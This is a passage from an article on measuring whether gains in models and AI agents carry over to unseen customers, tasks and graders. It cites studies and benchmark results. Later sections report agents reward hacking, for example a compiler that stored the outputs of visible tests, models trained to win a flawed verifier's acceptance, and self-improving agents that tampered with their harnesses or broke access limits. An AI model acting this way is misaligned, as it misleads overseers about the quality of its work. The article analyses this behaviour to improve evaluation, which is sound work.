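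For a time-based test, the groups may be weeks or outages, because next month will bring new ones. The random and later tests usually contain the same customers, so their gains tend to be correlated and the formula for the gap no longer holds. The ticket company can instead calculate the gap for each of the 12 customers and use the spread of those numbers, although this doesn't account for chance differences between the months it tested and other months. If groups are nested, such as users within customers, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) describes a cautious rule of thumb of using the level that gives the largest standard error.

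### When there are only a few customers

With few groups, standard errors that allow for groups are unreliable and usually too small. A partial remedy is to replace the usual 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate with a larger multiple from the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error. The multiple is 2.09 for 20 customers, 2.20 for 12 and 4.30 for three. Miller's formulas require many independent groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests and found that such intervals were too narrow even after adjusting for groups. They recommend Bayesian methods, which performed better in their simulations.

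Resampling doesn't give reliable error estimates when a test draws on only a few sources. Qiu drew tests of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole repositories. The intervals contained the agent's score on the full benchmark 91% of the time when the tests covered eight repositories, 53% when they covered two, and never when they covered one, since it's impossible to estimate how repositories differ from a single one.

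The successful method estimates the correlation from the public results of ten earlier agents and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the multiplier. These intervals were right 94% to 95% of the time, even with one repository. Qiu studied single scores, so a team applying the method to gains should estimate the correlation from the gains of its own earlier versions, measured for each customer.

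If the ticket company rotates its held-out customers, the variance and correlation from the example give a standard error of 4.7 points on the 2,400 later tickets, and the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. That interval is somewhat too narrow, because the rotated models share much of their training data. Roth found that the usual 95% intervals from five-fold cross-validation, which has the same overlap, contained the true value only 55% of the time. A company with 12 customers can detect a large gain for new customers, but not one of 3 points.

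### Two cases out of nineteen

An agent-tuning run in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) shows how easily people can take reassurance from a small holdout. One language model rewrote the instructions of an agent that edits contracts, and another judged the agent's edits. The system used 81 of the 100 test cases for tuning and held out the other 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and by 10.5 points on the held-out ones. Wahi argues that the similar gains are "unlikely to be coincidence" and calls this the one result in the paper that supports a claim of generalisation.

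The gains are a net nine cases out of 81 and a net two out of 19. Wahi doesn't report how many held-out cases changed in each direction. At best, the new instructions fixed two and broke none. If instructions with no real effect changed the outcome on two cases, they would improve both by chance 25% of the time. If the new instructions fixed three and broke one, chance would do at least as well 31% of the time.

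The similarity between the 11.1% tuning gain and the 10.5% gain on these 19 cases adds little evidence that the gain generalises. With 19 cases, the gain comes in steps of 5.3 percentage points, and 10.5 is the closest possible value to 11.1. If the new instructions change the outcome on a quarter of all cases, a net gain of exactly two cases would occur 19% of the time if the full tuning gain carried over, and 12% of the time if none of it did. If they change the outcome on only one case in nine, the minimum that could produce the tuning gain, these probabilities are 29% and 10%. The result therefore favours generalisation by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.

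Wahi also notes that repeating an unchanged test typically changed the result by at most one case. This reflects noise between runs, but not the chance variation from which 19 cases were held out. By Miller's formula for planning tests, a test would need roughly 60 to 160 independent held-out cases to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gain, depending on how often the two versions disagree.

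Even a larger holdout of this kind would not have shown whether the gain holds for later contracts or new clients. The 19 cases came from the same collection as the other 81 and were chosen so that both parts had the same share of passes and failures before tuning, which makes this a form of random holdout. The same judge also scored both parts, so a change that fit the judge's biases without any real improvement would have raised both scores.

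Wahi acknowledges most of these limits. It says that its figures come from single runs, that no result should be read as statistically significant, and that its other holdouts, of four to eight cases, reveal little beyond gross failure. Its stated settings allow at most eight held-out cases, and it doesn't explain why this run had 19. The gain may well be real, but Wahi is wrong to claim that 19 cases are enough to show it.

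### A decision rule set in advance

A team that sees the results first can nearly always find a reason to release a version it likes. It can avoid this by writing down a rule before anyone opens the holdout. For a version meant for new customers, the rule could be:

1. State the smallest gain on unseen customers that would justify a release, such as 2 points. For a change that costs nothing to run or maintain, it can be zero.
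2. Fix the test customers, the number of tasks and runs, and the method for calculating the interval.
3. Use earlier results to estimate the standard error. The smallest gain that the test would detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors above the minimum, and somewhat more with few customers. If nobody expects a gain that large, find more customers before running the test.
4. Run both versions. Release the new one if the whole 95% interval for its gain on unseen customers is above the minimum, and reject it if the whole interval is below. Anything else is inconclusive.
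5. Say what happens after an inconclusive result, including which version stays in use.

The decision depends on the gain on unseen customers, not on the gap, because a version that loses half of a large gain may still be worth releasing. In the example, the gain of 3 points has an interval from about −5 to 11 with 20 customers and from −0.7 to 6.7 with 200, so it is inconclusive in both cases. With 200 customers, though, the interval for the gap, from 0.2 to 9.8, just excludes zero. The team would then have fairly good evidence that the random holdout overstated the gain, but it still wouldn't know whether the remaining gain is worth having.

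For most teams, the sensible default after an inconclusive result is to keep the old version for new customers and extend the test once, by a number of customers fixed in advance. Checking after every new customer and stopping at the first good result would raise the chance of mistaking luck for a gain, much as picking the best of many versions does. With one planned extension, the team can use 97.5% intervals at both checks to keep the overall risk of error near 5%. If it has no more customers to test on, it can run the new version silently for customers as they join. A team that can easily undo a release may prefer to release after a positive but inconclusive result, as long as it set that rule beforehand and nobody records the gain as established.

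An inconclusive result doesn't show that there is no gap. In the example with 20 customers, the standard error of the gap is 4.2 points, so a gap has to exceed about 8 points before the test can distinguish it from luck. If the 8-point gain were entirely false, meaning the true gain on unseen customers was zero, the test would miss this about half the time with 20 customers and about one time in ten with 200.

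To claim that a gain carries over in full, a team has to choose the largest gap it would tolerate and show that the whole interval for the gap is below that limit. With a tolerance of 2 points, neither test could support the claim even if the two measured gains were equal, because the interval would still reach about 8 points with 20 customers and about 5 with 200.

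## Holdouts for AI agents

Tuning improved the contract-editing agent in the 19-case test by rewriting only its instructions, without retraining its language model. An agent also has tools, a harness that controls what the model sees and when it stops, and often a memory of earlier work. Developers, or the agent itself, can fit any of these to a test. A prompt may include examples from one customer, a tool may depend on the layout of one website, and a memory may contain the answer to a task the agent has already seen.

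A team testing an AI agent can hold out individual tasks, code projects, websites, whole benchmarks, customers or later periods. As with an ordinary model, the choice depends on what will be new in use, but the team has more to keep away from the test data.

### Four levels of generality

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) points out that agent benchmarks typically have only a few hundred tasks and that a developer can program knowledge of those tasks directly into an agent. In principle, a lookup table could score 100% on many of these benchmarks. The paper distinguishes four levels of generality, each with its own kind of holdout, and checks whether 17 benchmarks have a suitable one.

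| What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task in fixed conditions, such as school arithmetic (distribution-specific) | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One kind of task in changing conditions, such as booking flights after the website changes (task-specific) | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing (domain-general) | Whole kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
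| Tasks in many domains (general-purpose) | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

A random split is enough for the first level. The second level needs a time-based or source-held-out split, depending on what is likely to change. At the third level, testing the agent on a new website is not enough if it does the same kind of job there as it did during tuning.

The total of 5 out of 17 is generous because Kapoor and colleagues also counted benchmarks whose developers had only said they would add a holdout. Seven benchmarks had no holdout and no announced plan for one. The count dates from July 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level a benchmark's developers intended.

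The WebArena benchmark has 812 tasks on copies of six websites and no held-out tasks. Its top agent at the time, STeP, scored 35.8%, over 10 points more than the next. STeP contained hand-written routines for the benchmark's own tasks. For example, it opened a user's profile on the copy of Reddit by adding a fixed ending to the web address. This would stop working if the site changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues accept that this approach made sense for STeP's developers, who wanted to solve a known list of tasks. But a company choosing a web agent from the leaderboard would have learned little about how STeP handles other sites.

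Some newer coding benchmarks make it easier to test agents on unfamiliar projects. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), SWE-rebench supports tests on fresh tasks from code projects that are absent from the training tasks. DeepSWE has 113 newly written tasks from 91 projects, and its solutions were never added to the projects' public code. Because it has barely more than one task per project, its score depends little on how well an agent knows any one project. But developers can tune an agent on any public benchmark, so they still need to set aside some projects that they don't use for tuning.

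### Self-improvement on random halves of a benchmark

In several 2026 studies, language models rewrote an agent's harness or memory while the weights stayed fixed. The studies differ in what they held out of tuning, so their gains support different claims.

In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave the model that edits the harness a record of earlier edits, the reasons for them and their results. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, ignoring category, difficulty and source, and gave the editing model results from only one half. They also ran the improved harness, before any further tuning, on benchmarks that had not been used to improve it. The table compares its gains over the original harness in three of their six settings, all with the same language model.

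| Original harness | Gain on tuning half, in points | Gain on held-out half | Gain on new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE (coding) | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Terminus-2 (coding) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| FewShotAll (text classification) | 6.6 | 6.4 | −2.8 |

None of the gain seems to have been lost on the random halves, and in five of the six settings it was larger on the held-out half. On the new benchmarks, the six gains ranged from −2.8 to 2.8 points and averaged about 0.7.

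The text classification result is the clearest warning. Both halves contained examples from the same three datasets, so testing on the held-out half could not show whether the new harness worked only on those datasets. The new harness did worse than the original on eight other datasets, with a surviving share of about −0.4.

The coding results are less clear. The original harnesses solved over 85% of the first benchmark but under 20% of the new one, so the same improvement could easily raise the two scores by different amounts. The new coding benchmark also had only 33 held-out tasks with five attempts each, so a gain of 1.8 points is three more successful attempts out of 165.

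The random split supports the claim that the harness does better on other tasks from the same benchmark with the same model. Changing the model can undo the gain. When Yu and colleagues tuned harnesses with Claude Opus 5.5 and then ran them with Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same benchmarks, the tuned harnesses scored 0.6 to 5.5 points below the originals in all four domains. A company that expects to replace its model should also test the harness with the replacement.

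They also tested whether the record of earlier edits helps when tuning continues on a new coding benchmark. Over ten pairs of runs, scores ended 2.4 points higher with the record than without it (95% interval 1.1 to 3.7). The interval accounts for variation between tuning runs but not for the choice of the 33 tasks, so the advantage on other tasks is less certain.

### DarwinX: four tests with different meanings

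DarwinX keeps many versions of a harness, tests small edits to them, and combines versions that solve different tasks. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) report an average gain of about 17 points across four benchmarks, but this average combines tests that measure different things.

| Tuned on | Tested on | Gain | Claim the test supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 | The same 89 tasks | 7.7 points | The method can fit this set |
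| 94 tasks in TerminalWorld | 41 other TerminalWorld tasks | 7.3 points | The harness helps with similar new tasks |
| 300 artificial tasks for ten web applications | 1,260 real tasks in the same applications | 49.5 points | The harness helps with new tasks in known applications |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 3.4 points over a different harness | The harness also works on another benchmark |

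In the TerminalWorld test, the score on the tuning tasks rose from 50.5% to 100%, while the number of held-out tasks solved rose from 25 to 28 of 41. The tuning scores exaggerate the gain because they come from a changing subset of tasks used to select versions. The net gain of three held-out tasks could be due to chance. Even if the new harness fixed three tasks and broke none, a change with no real effect would do as well one time in eight.

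With GPT-5.5 as the model, the total again rose by three, from 20 to 23. But three of the original harness's runs failed because of infrastructure problems, and Zhang and colleagues counted these as unsolved. If the original harness would have solved those three tasks, there was no gain.

The paper calls the web test its strongest evidence that the method isn't specific to command-line work. The test uses new tasks and a different kind of grader, and a gain of 49.5 points on 1,260 tasks is far too large to be luck. But the artificial tasks came from descriptions of the same ten applications, so no website was new. The starting harness was also built for coding and scored only 43.5%. Browser Use, an existing web harness, scored 86.1% with the same model. The final score was 93.0%, so a company that already used Browser Use would gain about 7 points.

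The last test differs most from the tuning tasks, but its 3.4-point lead is over a separate reference harness, so it doesn't measure how much the tuning helped. OpenAI had also stopped using SWE-bench Verified by then because of contamination and faulty tests. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the method produces "general agent competence" is not fully supported by these results.

### Benchmarks never used in tuning

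In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), an agent started with a 49-line harness, worked on tasks from five benchmarks, and rewrote the harness after each of five batches. It met each of the 300 tuning tasks only once, so there is no before-and-after gain to report on them. Xu tested the resulting harness on separate tasks from the same benchmarks and then, for GPT-5.6 Sol, on five benchmarks not used in the tuning.

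On held-out tasks from the original benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0 points on average, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 8.6. GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 9.2 points, mainly because its new harness deleted too much of the conversation, including users' requests. The process would not have prevented this, because it only required a new version to run without crashing.

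GPT-5.6 Sol gained an average of 12.5 points on the five new benchmarks, but nearly all of this came from BrowseComp-Plus, where its score rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness passed the full output of every command to the model, and on 65 tasks this exceeded the model's input limit and ended the run. With the new harness, which shortens long outputs, the model solved 57 of those 65 tasks. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the results don't show that the gain grew on unfamiliar work.

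The BrowseComp-Plus gain did not come from gaming the benchmark, because real users also run commands with long outputs. But most working harnesses already handle them. Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, averaged 71.2% on the new benchmarks, and the evolved harness averaged 70.9%. Xu's split supports the claim that the agent can repair a bare harness in ways that carry over to other benchmarks, but the evolved harness offered no average gain to a team that already uses Codex.

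Xu then continued the tuning on a sixth benchmark, Claw-Eval. The score on its held-out tasks rose by 2.5 points, but the average on the original five benchmarks fell by 2.7. One new rule had made a category of tasks impossible in one of the original benchmarks. Xu had mixed 20 old tasks into each batch to prevent such damage, but the last batch happened to contain none from that category. So developers who test an agent on new customers also need to test it on existing customers, covering every common type of request.

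### Repairing a failure without learning from it

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. They selected tasks that an agent had failed three times in a row and let it learn only from further failures, without telling it the scores or correct answers. They tested three methods, which store lessons as memories, written skills or harness guidance. After each update, the agent retried the failed tasks. Separately, it attempted a fixed set of held-out tasks with its memory frozen.

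When agents retried tasks they had failed on four websites from a corrected version of WebArena, they solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of them. On the held-out tasks, most scored the same as at the start or lower. On the Reddit site, one Qwen model solved 11.1% of its earlier failures, but its held-out score fell from 15 to 13 of 27 tasks. A smaller Qwen model's held-out score fell from 7 to 2. In one of the exceptions, on a simulated shopping site, another Qwen model's average held-out score rose from 21.6 to 32.2 out of 100.

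Some of the repairs may be due to luck. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task fails it three times in a row 73% of the time, and it may succeed on a later attempt without having learned anything. The tuning tasks were also much harder for the agent than the held-out ones, so some lessons may not have suited ordinary tasks.

False lessons explain only part of the poor transfer. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified, agents repaired slightly more of the old failures, but in four of five cases their final held-out score was no better than with no lessons. Many correct lessons were tied to the details of one task. Learning from successful runs helped considerably more, so the poor results are probably too pessimistic for a company whose agent often succeeds.

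They support a narrower claim that fixing a failed task is weak evidence that the agent will complete the next one, even on the same website. A developer who changes a prompt until yesterday's failed ticket passes has shown only that the agent can now handle that ticket.

### SWE-bench Pro: code projects as sources

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) applies the source-held-out design to coding agents. It takes 1,865 tasks from the histories of 41 code projects and divides them by project.

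| Part | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 public projects | Anyone can use the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other public projects | Tasks and scores are private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 projects bought from startups | Tasks are private, scores are public |

If a team tunes its agent on the public tasks, the held-out part should expose gains that depend on those tasks or their 11 projects. It can't rule out that a model has memorised the code, because its 12 projects, though different, are also public. Deng and colleagues chose public projects with licences that should discourage AI companies from training on them but can't prevent it. The commercial part protects better against memorisation because its code comes from startups and is private, although that code may also be harder to work with for other reasons.

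Comparing scores on the public and held-out parts would reveal the most about overfitting, because Deng and colleagues built the held-out part to resemble the public one. But Scale Labs, which publishes the rankings on its *SWE-Bench Pro* page, says there that the page will not include scores on the held-out part, so outsiders can compare only the public and commercial parts.

On the public part, Scale Labs' highest score is 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1, followed by GPT-5.4 with 59.1%. The table does not include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be one reason its top score is below the 80.3% that OpenAI has cited. Morph, a software company that copied the commercial rankings on 14 September 2026, reports that Muse Spark 1.1 scored 10.0 points lower in those rankings (51.5%) and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 points lower (43.4%).

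Both models used the same harness, so the gap between their scores is a fairer guide than the drop in each model's score. Muse Spark 1.1 leads GPT-5.4 by 2.4 points on the public projects and 8.1 on the commercial ones. Switching to it would therefore look more worthwhile for private code, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that its lead is larger there.

Older scores are easy to misread. Morph lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public part and 14.9% on the commercial part, a drop of 27 points. In an earlier comparison by Scale Labs, GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%, a drop of only 8 points. The later public score probably benefited from a limit of 250 steps per task, up from 50 in earlier runs. The two parts may also differ in how many faulty tasks they contain, but OpenAI's audit covered only the public tasks. In one task that OpenAI found broken, the description specified a single space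 but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder.

The published margins of error, about 3.6 points for a public score near 50%, match a calculation that treats all 731 tasks as independent. These margins are too narrow for a claim about other code projects. If results within a project had a correlation of 0.03, which is what Qiu typically found for the projects in SWE-bench Verified, the margin would grow to about 6 points. On the commercial part, which has fewer than half as many tasks, it would be only about 7 points because the tasks come from more projects.

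A team can make its own split within the public part by tuning on some of the 11 projects and testing on the rest. *SkillsVote* (2026), which tested agents that collect written skills, reset those skills between projects, so nothing learned in one could help in another. Its task breakdown shows that the projects are uneven in size, and the only TypeScript project has just 20 tasks. Rotating the held-out projects avoids relying on one that small.

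Task order also matters when an agent keeps its memory between tasks. The code for a later task usually contains the fixes for earlier tasks in the same project. An agent that does the later task first could store one of those fixes and use it to solve the earlier task. The agent should therefore take each project's tasks in date order.

### A procedure for an agent that learns from customers

Suppose the ticket company replaces its routing model with an agent that answers tickets and writes down lessons as it works. The agent saves some lessons in a memory shared by all customers and others in a memory for one customer. The company wants to know whether a new version of the agent will help its current customers next month and customers who join later.

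No published study appears to have tested a full procedure for this case. The procedure below combines the split by customer and date described earlier with two precautions from Zhao and colleagues, who froze all memory during their held-out tests and kept the results out of later learning.

1. **Record where each lesson came from.** Every memory entry needs the customer, the date and the tickets behind it. Yu and colleagues' record of edits similarly notes the benchmark, model and round for each attempt.
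2. **Rebuild the agent's memory without the held-out customers.** Set aside three of the 12 customers. Start both versions with an empty memory and let them work through the other nine customers' tickets from months 1 to 10, in date order. Prompts and tools must not contain anything that developers learned from the three.
3. **Freeze everything at the end of month 10.** This includes the model version, prompts, tools, harness code, shared memory, the nine customers' own memories and any searchable archive of old tickets. Save one copy for each version.
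4. **Test with learning switched off.** Run both versions on tickets from months 11 and 12, separately for the nine known and three new customers. Restore the saved copy before every ticket and every repeated attempt. The new customers get the shared memory and an empty memory of their own.
5. **Test again with learning switched on.** Start from fresh copies and give the agent the tickets in date order. Score each answer before the agent receives any feedback on it, and deliver the feedback only after the delay it would have in real use.
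6. **Delete what the test produced.** Save the scores where neither the agent nor any program that edits its harness can read them. Then delete the test copies of the memory, along with their logs, stored search results and conversation records.
7. **Treat the test tickets as used.** Once the company has chosen a version, the live agent can learn from all 12 customers. The next test then needs later months and customers that the next version hasn't learned from.

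Rebuilding the memory in step 2 is expensive, but deleting the three customers' entries from the live memory isn't a safe substitute. The agent may have merged a lesson from customer 11 with one from customer 4, or a developer may have rewritten the prompt after reading customer 11's complaints. If the company can't afford the rebuild, it can test on new customers before the agent starts learning from them.

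Steps 4 and 5 measure different things. With learning off, the test measures what a version can do on the day of its release. A version that learns quickly may do poorly on this test but still be the better choice after a month. With learning on, the test includes the improvement from learning, but one early mistake can affect hundreds of later answers, so the tickets are no longer independent. The company would need to repeat the full two-month test, or compare results by customer, to see how much the outcome varies.

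Another run can show where a gain comes from. Suppose the new version gains 6 points on later tickets from known customers, but only 1 point when the company removes both versions' memories of those customers. About 5 points depend on knowing the customer. Current customers will keep that benefit, while a new customer will start with roughly the 1-point gain and may get more as the agent learns. Results for the held-out customers with learning switched on show how long that takes.

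If the agent tries each ticket five times and keeps its memory between attempts, it can learn the answer to the second attempt from the first. Its average score then rises, even though a real customer would have received the first answer.

To check its precautions, the company can add a few practice tickets with an invented error code to the test run and give the agent an invented fix as feedback. After step 6, it asks the live agent about the code. If the agent knows the fix, information is still leaking out of the test through some memory, log or archive, and the company should find that path before it trusts the next result.

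## Gains that survive every split

The ticket company can keep customers, months and agent memories strictly apart and still measure a false gain. All its tests use the same grader, and usually the same ticket format, tools and time limits. If a new version scores higher because of a flaw in one of these, it will score higher on every set of tickets. To detect that the gain is false, the company has to change something other than the choice of tickets.

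### One flawed grader, three sets of tickets

Suppose the grader is a language model that sometimes accepts wrong answers that sound confident. With the old agent, it accepts a wrong answer on 4% of tickets. A developer then tells the agent to sound more confident, and the grader now accepts a wrong answer on 12% of tickets, while the share of correct answers stays the same.

| Test tickets | Correct answers, both versions | Old score | New score | Measured gain |
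|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70% | 74% | 82% | 8 points |
| Later | 65% | 69% | 77% | 8 points |
| Unseen customers | 50% | 54% | 62% | 8 points |

The true gain is zero in every row, but the surviving share is 1 for both later tickets and unseen customers, as it would be for a real improvement. It can even be higher than 1. If a share p of answers is correct and the grader accepts a share f of the wrong ones, the score is

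p + (1 − p)·f

A version that raises f from 10% to 30% without changing p gains 6 points on the random tickets, 7 on the later ones and 10 on those from unseen customers. The false gain is largest on the hardest tickets because they produce the most wrong answers.

Training against a flawed grader can produce this effect on a large scale. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to give answers that a grader accepts. On test problems, the share of accepted answers rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This is an extreme case, because more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, but acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs.

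Training may also favour the exploits that splits can't expose. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the grader accepted certain wrong answers as well as the right one, and the experiments varied how many tasks shared each accepted wrong answer. Training suppressed exploits that worked on few tasks and amplified those that worked on many. An exploit that works on many tasks is likely to work in both the training and test sets.

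### Changing the format but not the task

In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in how a benchmark presents its tasks. One of their benchmarks, OfficeQA, asks questions about US Treasury documents. In 95.2% of cases where a document states a unit, such as millions of dollars, a table begins on the next line. A harness that looks for units just above tables would do well even on held-out questions, but could fail on documents laid out differently. Zhu and colleagues call this a benchmark-wide shortcut. They don't object to prompting the model to keep track of units, because the task requires that.

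Their method, CHASE, looks for such shortcuts while an agent improves a harness:

1. One agent edits the harness to raise its score on a set of tuning tasks.
2. A second agent proposes eight changes to the presentation, such as the order of search results or the format of a tool's output. Programs check that the questions, answers, available information and grading stay the same.
3. Two of the proposals run on a second set of tasks, and the more damaging one runs again on a third set.
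4. If the harness loses enough of its gain there, the change joins an archive. Later versions may lose at most 5 points of their gain under any archived change.

The loss is the harness's gain over the original harness in the usual format, minus its gain in the changed format.

The table compares CHASE with HarnessEvolve, a method that checks its edits on held-out tasks but doesn't vary the format. All gains are in points over the original harness, on tasks that neither method used for tuning.

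| Benchmark | Test tasks | HarnessEvolve, usual format | HarnessEvolve, changed format | CHASE, usual format | CHASE, changed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Ledger (synthetic accounts) | 208 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| OfficeQA | 76 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| FinanceBench (company filings) | 45 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (hard tasks) | 21 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 11.4 | 10.5 |

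Syn-Ledger gives the clearest evidence because Zhu and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves. Each task has 12 documents, two of which contain the necessary figures. In the usual format, those two tend to have features such as short file names and early positions in the search results. The changed format removes these patterns. Only about a quarter of HarnessEvolve's gain survived the change, and those 3 points could be due to chance. The original harness's score also fell, from 82% to 15%, so the changed format is much harder as well as fairer.

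The evidence from real documents is weaker. In the first round on OfficeQA, a harness that had gained 8.2 points on the tuning questions scored 5.1 points lower than the original after a format change. The second agent had proposed moving the notes about units, but the program that ran only renamed and nested a field in the search results. When Zhu and colleagues moved the notes as well, scores hardly changed. So the gain seems to have depended on the output format, but the experiment doesn't show that the harness relied on where units appear.

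On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the change put tags around the task description and reversed the order of fields in tool outputs. The final difference between CHASE and HarnessEvolve on this benchmark was not significant. During the search, the same change raised an earlier harness's gain by 16 points on one set of ten tasks and lowered it by 16 points on another, so a loss on ten tasks may be mostly noise.

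Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much of a gain can depend on shortcuts, provided that the archived changes together can remove all of them. In the simplest case, the limit is the largest measured loss plus

√(8·ln(4m/α)/n)

where m is the number of formats, n is the number of test tasks, and the confidence is 1 − α/2. For two formats and OfficeQA's 76 test questions, this margin is 68 points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 14,000 questions.

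By design, CHASE keeps the answers and grading the same in every format, so a harness whose gain came from exploiting the grader would keep that gain in all of them.

### Hidden tests for the same program

Only a change in the tests can expose a gain that depends on the grader. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) makes this change for 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a full specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. An average of 93 hidden tests per task check combinations of the same features, which the specification also requires. For a database, the visible tests check joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test might need both in one query.

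The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many hidden ones. With Claude Code, the two pass rates differed by about 43 to 48 points. Large gaps were more common for bigger programs. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The worst case came from a task to build a compiler. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version stored the right outputs for the visible tests, so it passed 97% of those but none of the hidden ones. The search selected the later version because it used only the visible score. Holding out other programming tasks would not have exposed this trick if the agent could see their tests too, since it could have stored those outputs as well.

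Zhao and colleagues describe the whole gap as reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. That label seems too broad, because they found few deliberate exploits and more often found features that worked separately but not together. The distinction matters less to users, since the program is broken in both cases.

Showing the agent harder tests had mixed results. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's gap grew by 25 points under richer testing. A small gap doesn't prove that a program is correct, since the hidden tests can't cover every use.

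Prasad and colleagues found a similar pattern in BaitBench, their test with planted shortcuts. In the coin-flip task, accuracy was typically 25 points lower on the hidden data in runs judged to be reward hacking, and 0.5 points lower in the others. In the two numerical tasks, every run judged to be reward hacking did worse on the hidden data, as did 72% of the others. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so Prasad and colleagues call this a coherence check, not independent validation. A third model judged 59.5% of the runs to be reward hacking, close to the original 57.1%, but agreement between judges doesn't remove this problem if they see the same evidence.

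BaitBench also tested warning agents not to rely on leaks, duplicates and similar shortcuts. The warning reduced the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%, so a hidden test is still necessary even if the prompt forbids exploits.

### When reward hacking fell without being a target

Repeated self-improvement doesn't always increase reward hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues let an agent rewrite a research agent's code for eight days. They accepted seven of the 99 proposed rewrites because each improved results on private data the research agent couldn't see while it worked.

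Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on a kind of task they had not used to choose the rewrites. The agents had to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. Each agent could measure a program's speed only in isolation, but the researchers also ran the program as part of training a complete model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the program was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there.

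| Agent | Cases of reward hacking, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Original | 21 (55%) |
| After 47 steps | 15 (39%) |
| After 85 steps | 12 (32%) |
| Built by human engineers | 15 (39%) |

Srikanth and colleagues say these rates show that behaviour changed on held-out tasks, but not which rewrites caused the change. The final agent's code includes an instruction for the model to prefer solutions that generalise and a note that private data will decide its score. This instruction may have helped, but they didn't test its effect separately.

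The final agent leads the human-built one by only three cases, and the cases aren't fully independent because they share three types of model. The measure also counts legitimate programs that work poorly in training. An agent that found fewer speedups would have a lower rate too, so a low rate is an improvement only if the number of speedups that last in training doesn't also fall.

The final agent also repaired a scoring program that crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed. The repair was useful, but part of that version's higher grade may come from the scoring program no longer crashing. A team comparing versions should deny the agent access to the grader and rescore the old version after any repair.

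Other self-improving agents have behaved worse. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined real runs from different systems and consistently found edits that created false gains or broke rules, such as limits on what the agent may access. These edits often persisted through the versions that led to the best agent.

### Use a different grader

The easiest check is to save both versions' answers and score them again with a second grader, which requires no new agent runs. If the 8-point gain shrinks to 1 point, the two graders disagree about what improved, and a person should read the answers they scored differently.

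*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained with a weak grader, whose decisions were checked against those of a stronger panel of graders. In the medical runs, about 39% of the credit that the weak grader newly gave was wrong at first, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger training grader, the share of wrong credit did not trend upwards, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

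A second grader can share the first one's weaknesses, especially if both are language models with similar instructions, so the ticket company should test each grader on answers whose quality it already knows. It could take 100 correct replies, make a wrong copy of each by changing one important fact, and reword both versions to sound more confident. A grader that accepts many of the wrong copies has the flaw in the first example. *Gaia2* (2026) describes such tests with altered answers. In its experiments, an agent learned to overwhelm a model grader with increasingly complex text, and adding a style check stopped this.

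Some teams use the second grader only on answers that passed the first. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that examined code that had passed the tests and gave zero reward for successful hacks. Grading only these answers saves money, but it can't recover good answers that the first grader rejected. OpenAI warns that tests from public code projects can be too strict because their writers meant to check one particular change, not every valid solution. A version may therefore score higher just because it matches the expected solution more closely, while another may lose points for an equally good solution.

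### Alter the test conditions

The company can also rerun both versions with changes that shouldn't affect a good agent, such as reordering the fields in each ticket, renaming attached files or changing how search results look. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) alters values in public tests so an agent can't succeed by storing the published outputs. Its developers also attacked their own graders during development to find weaknesses.

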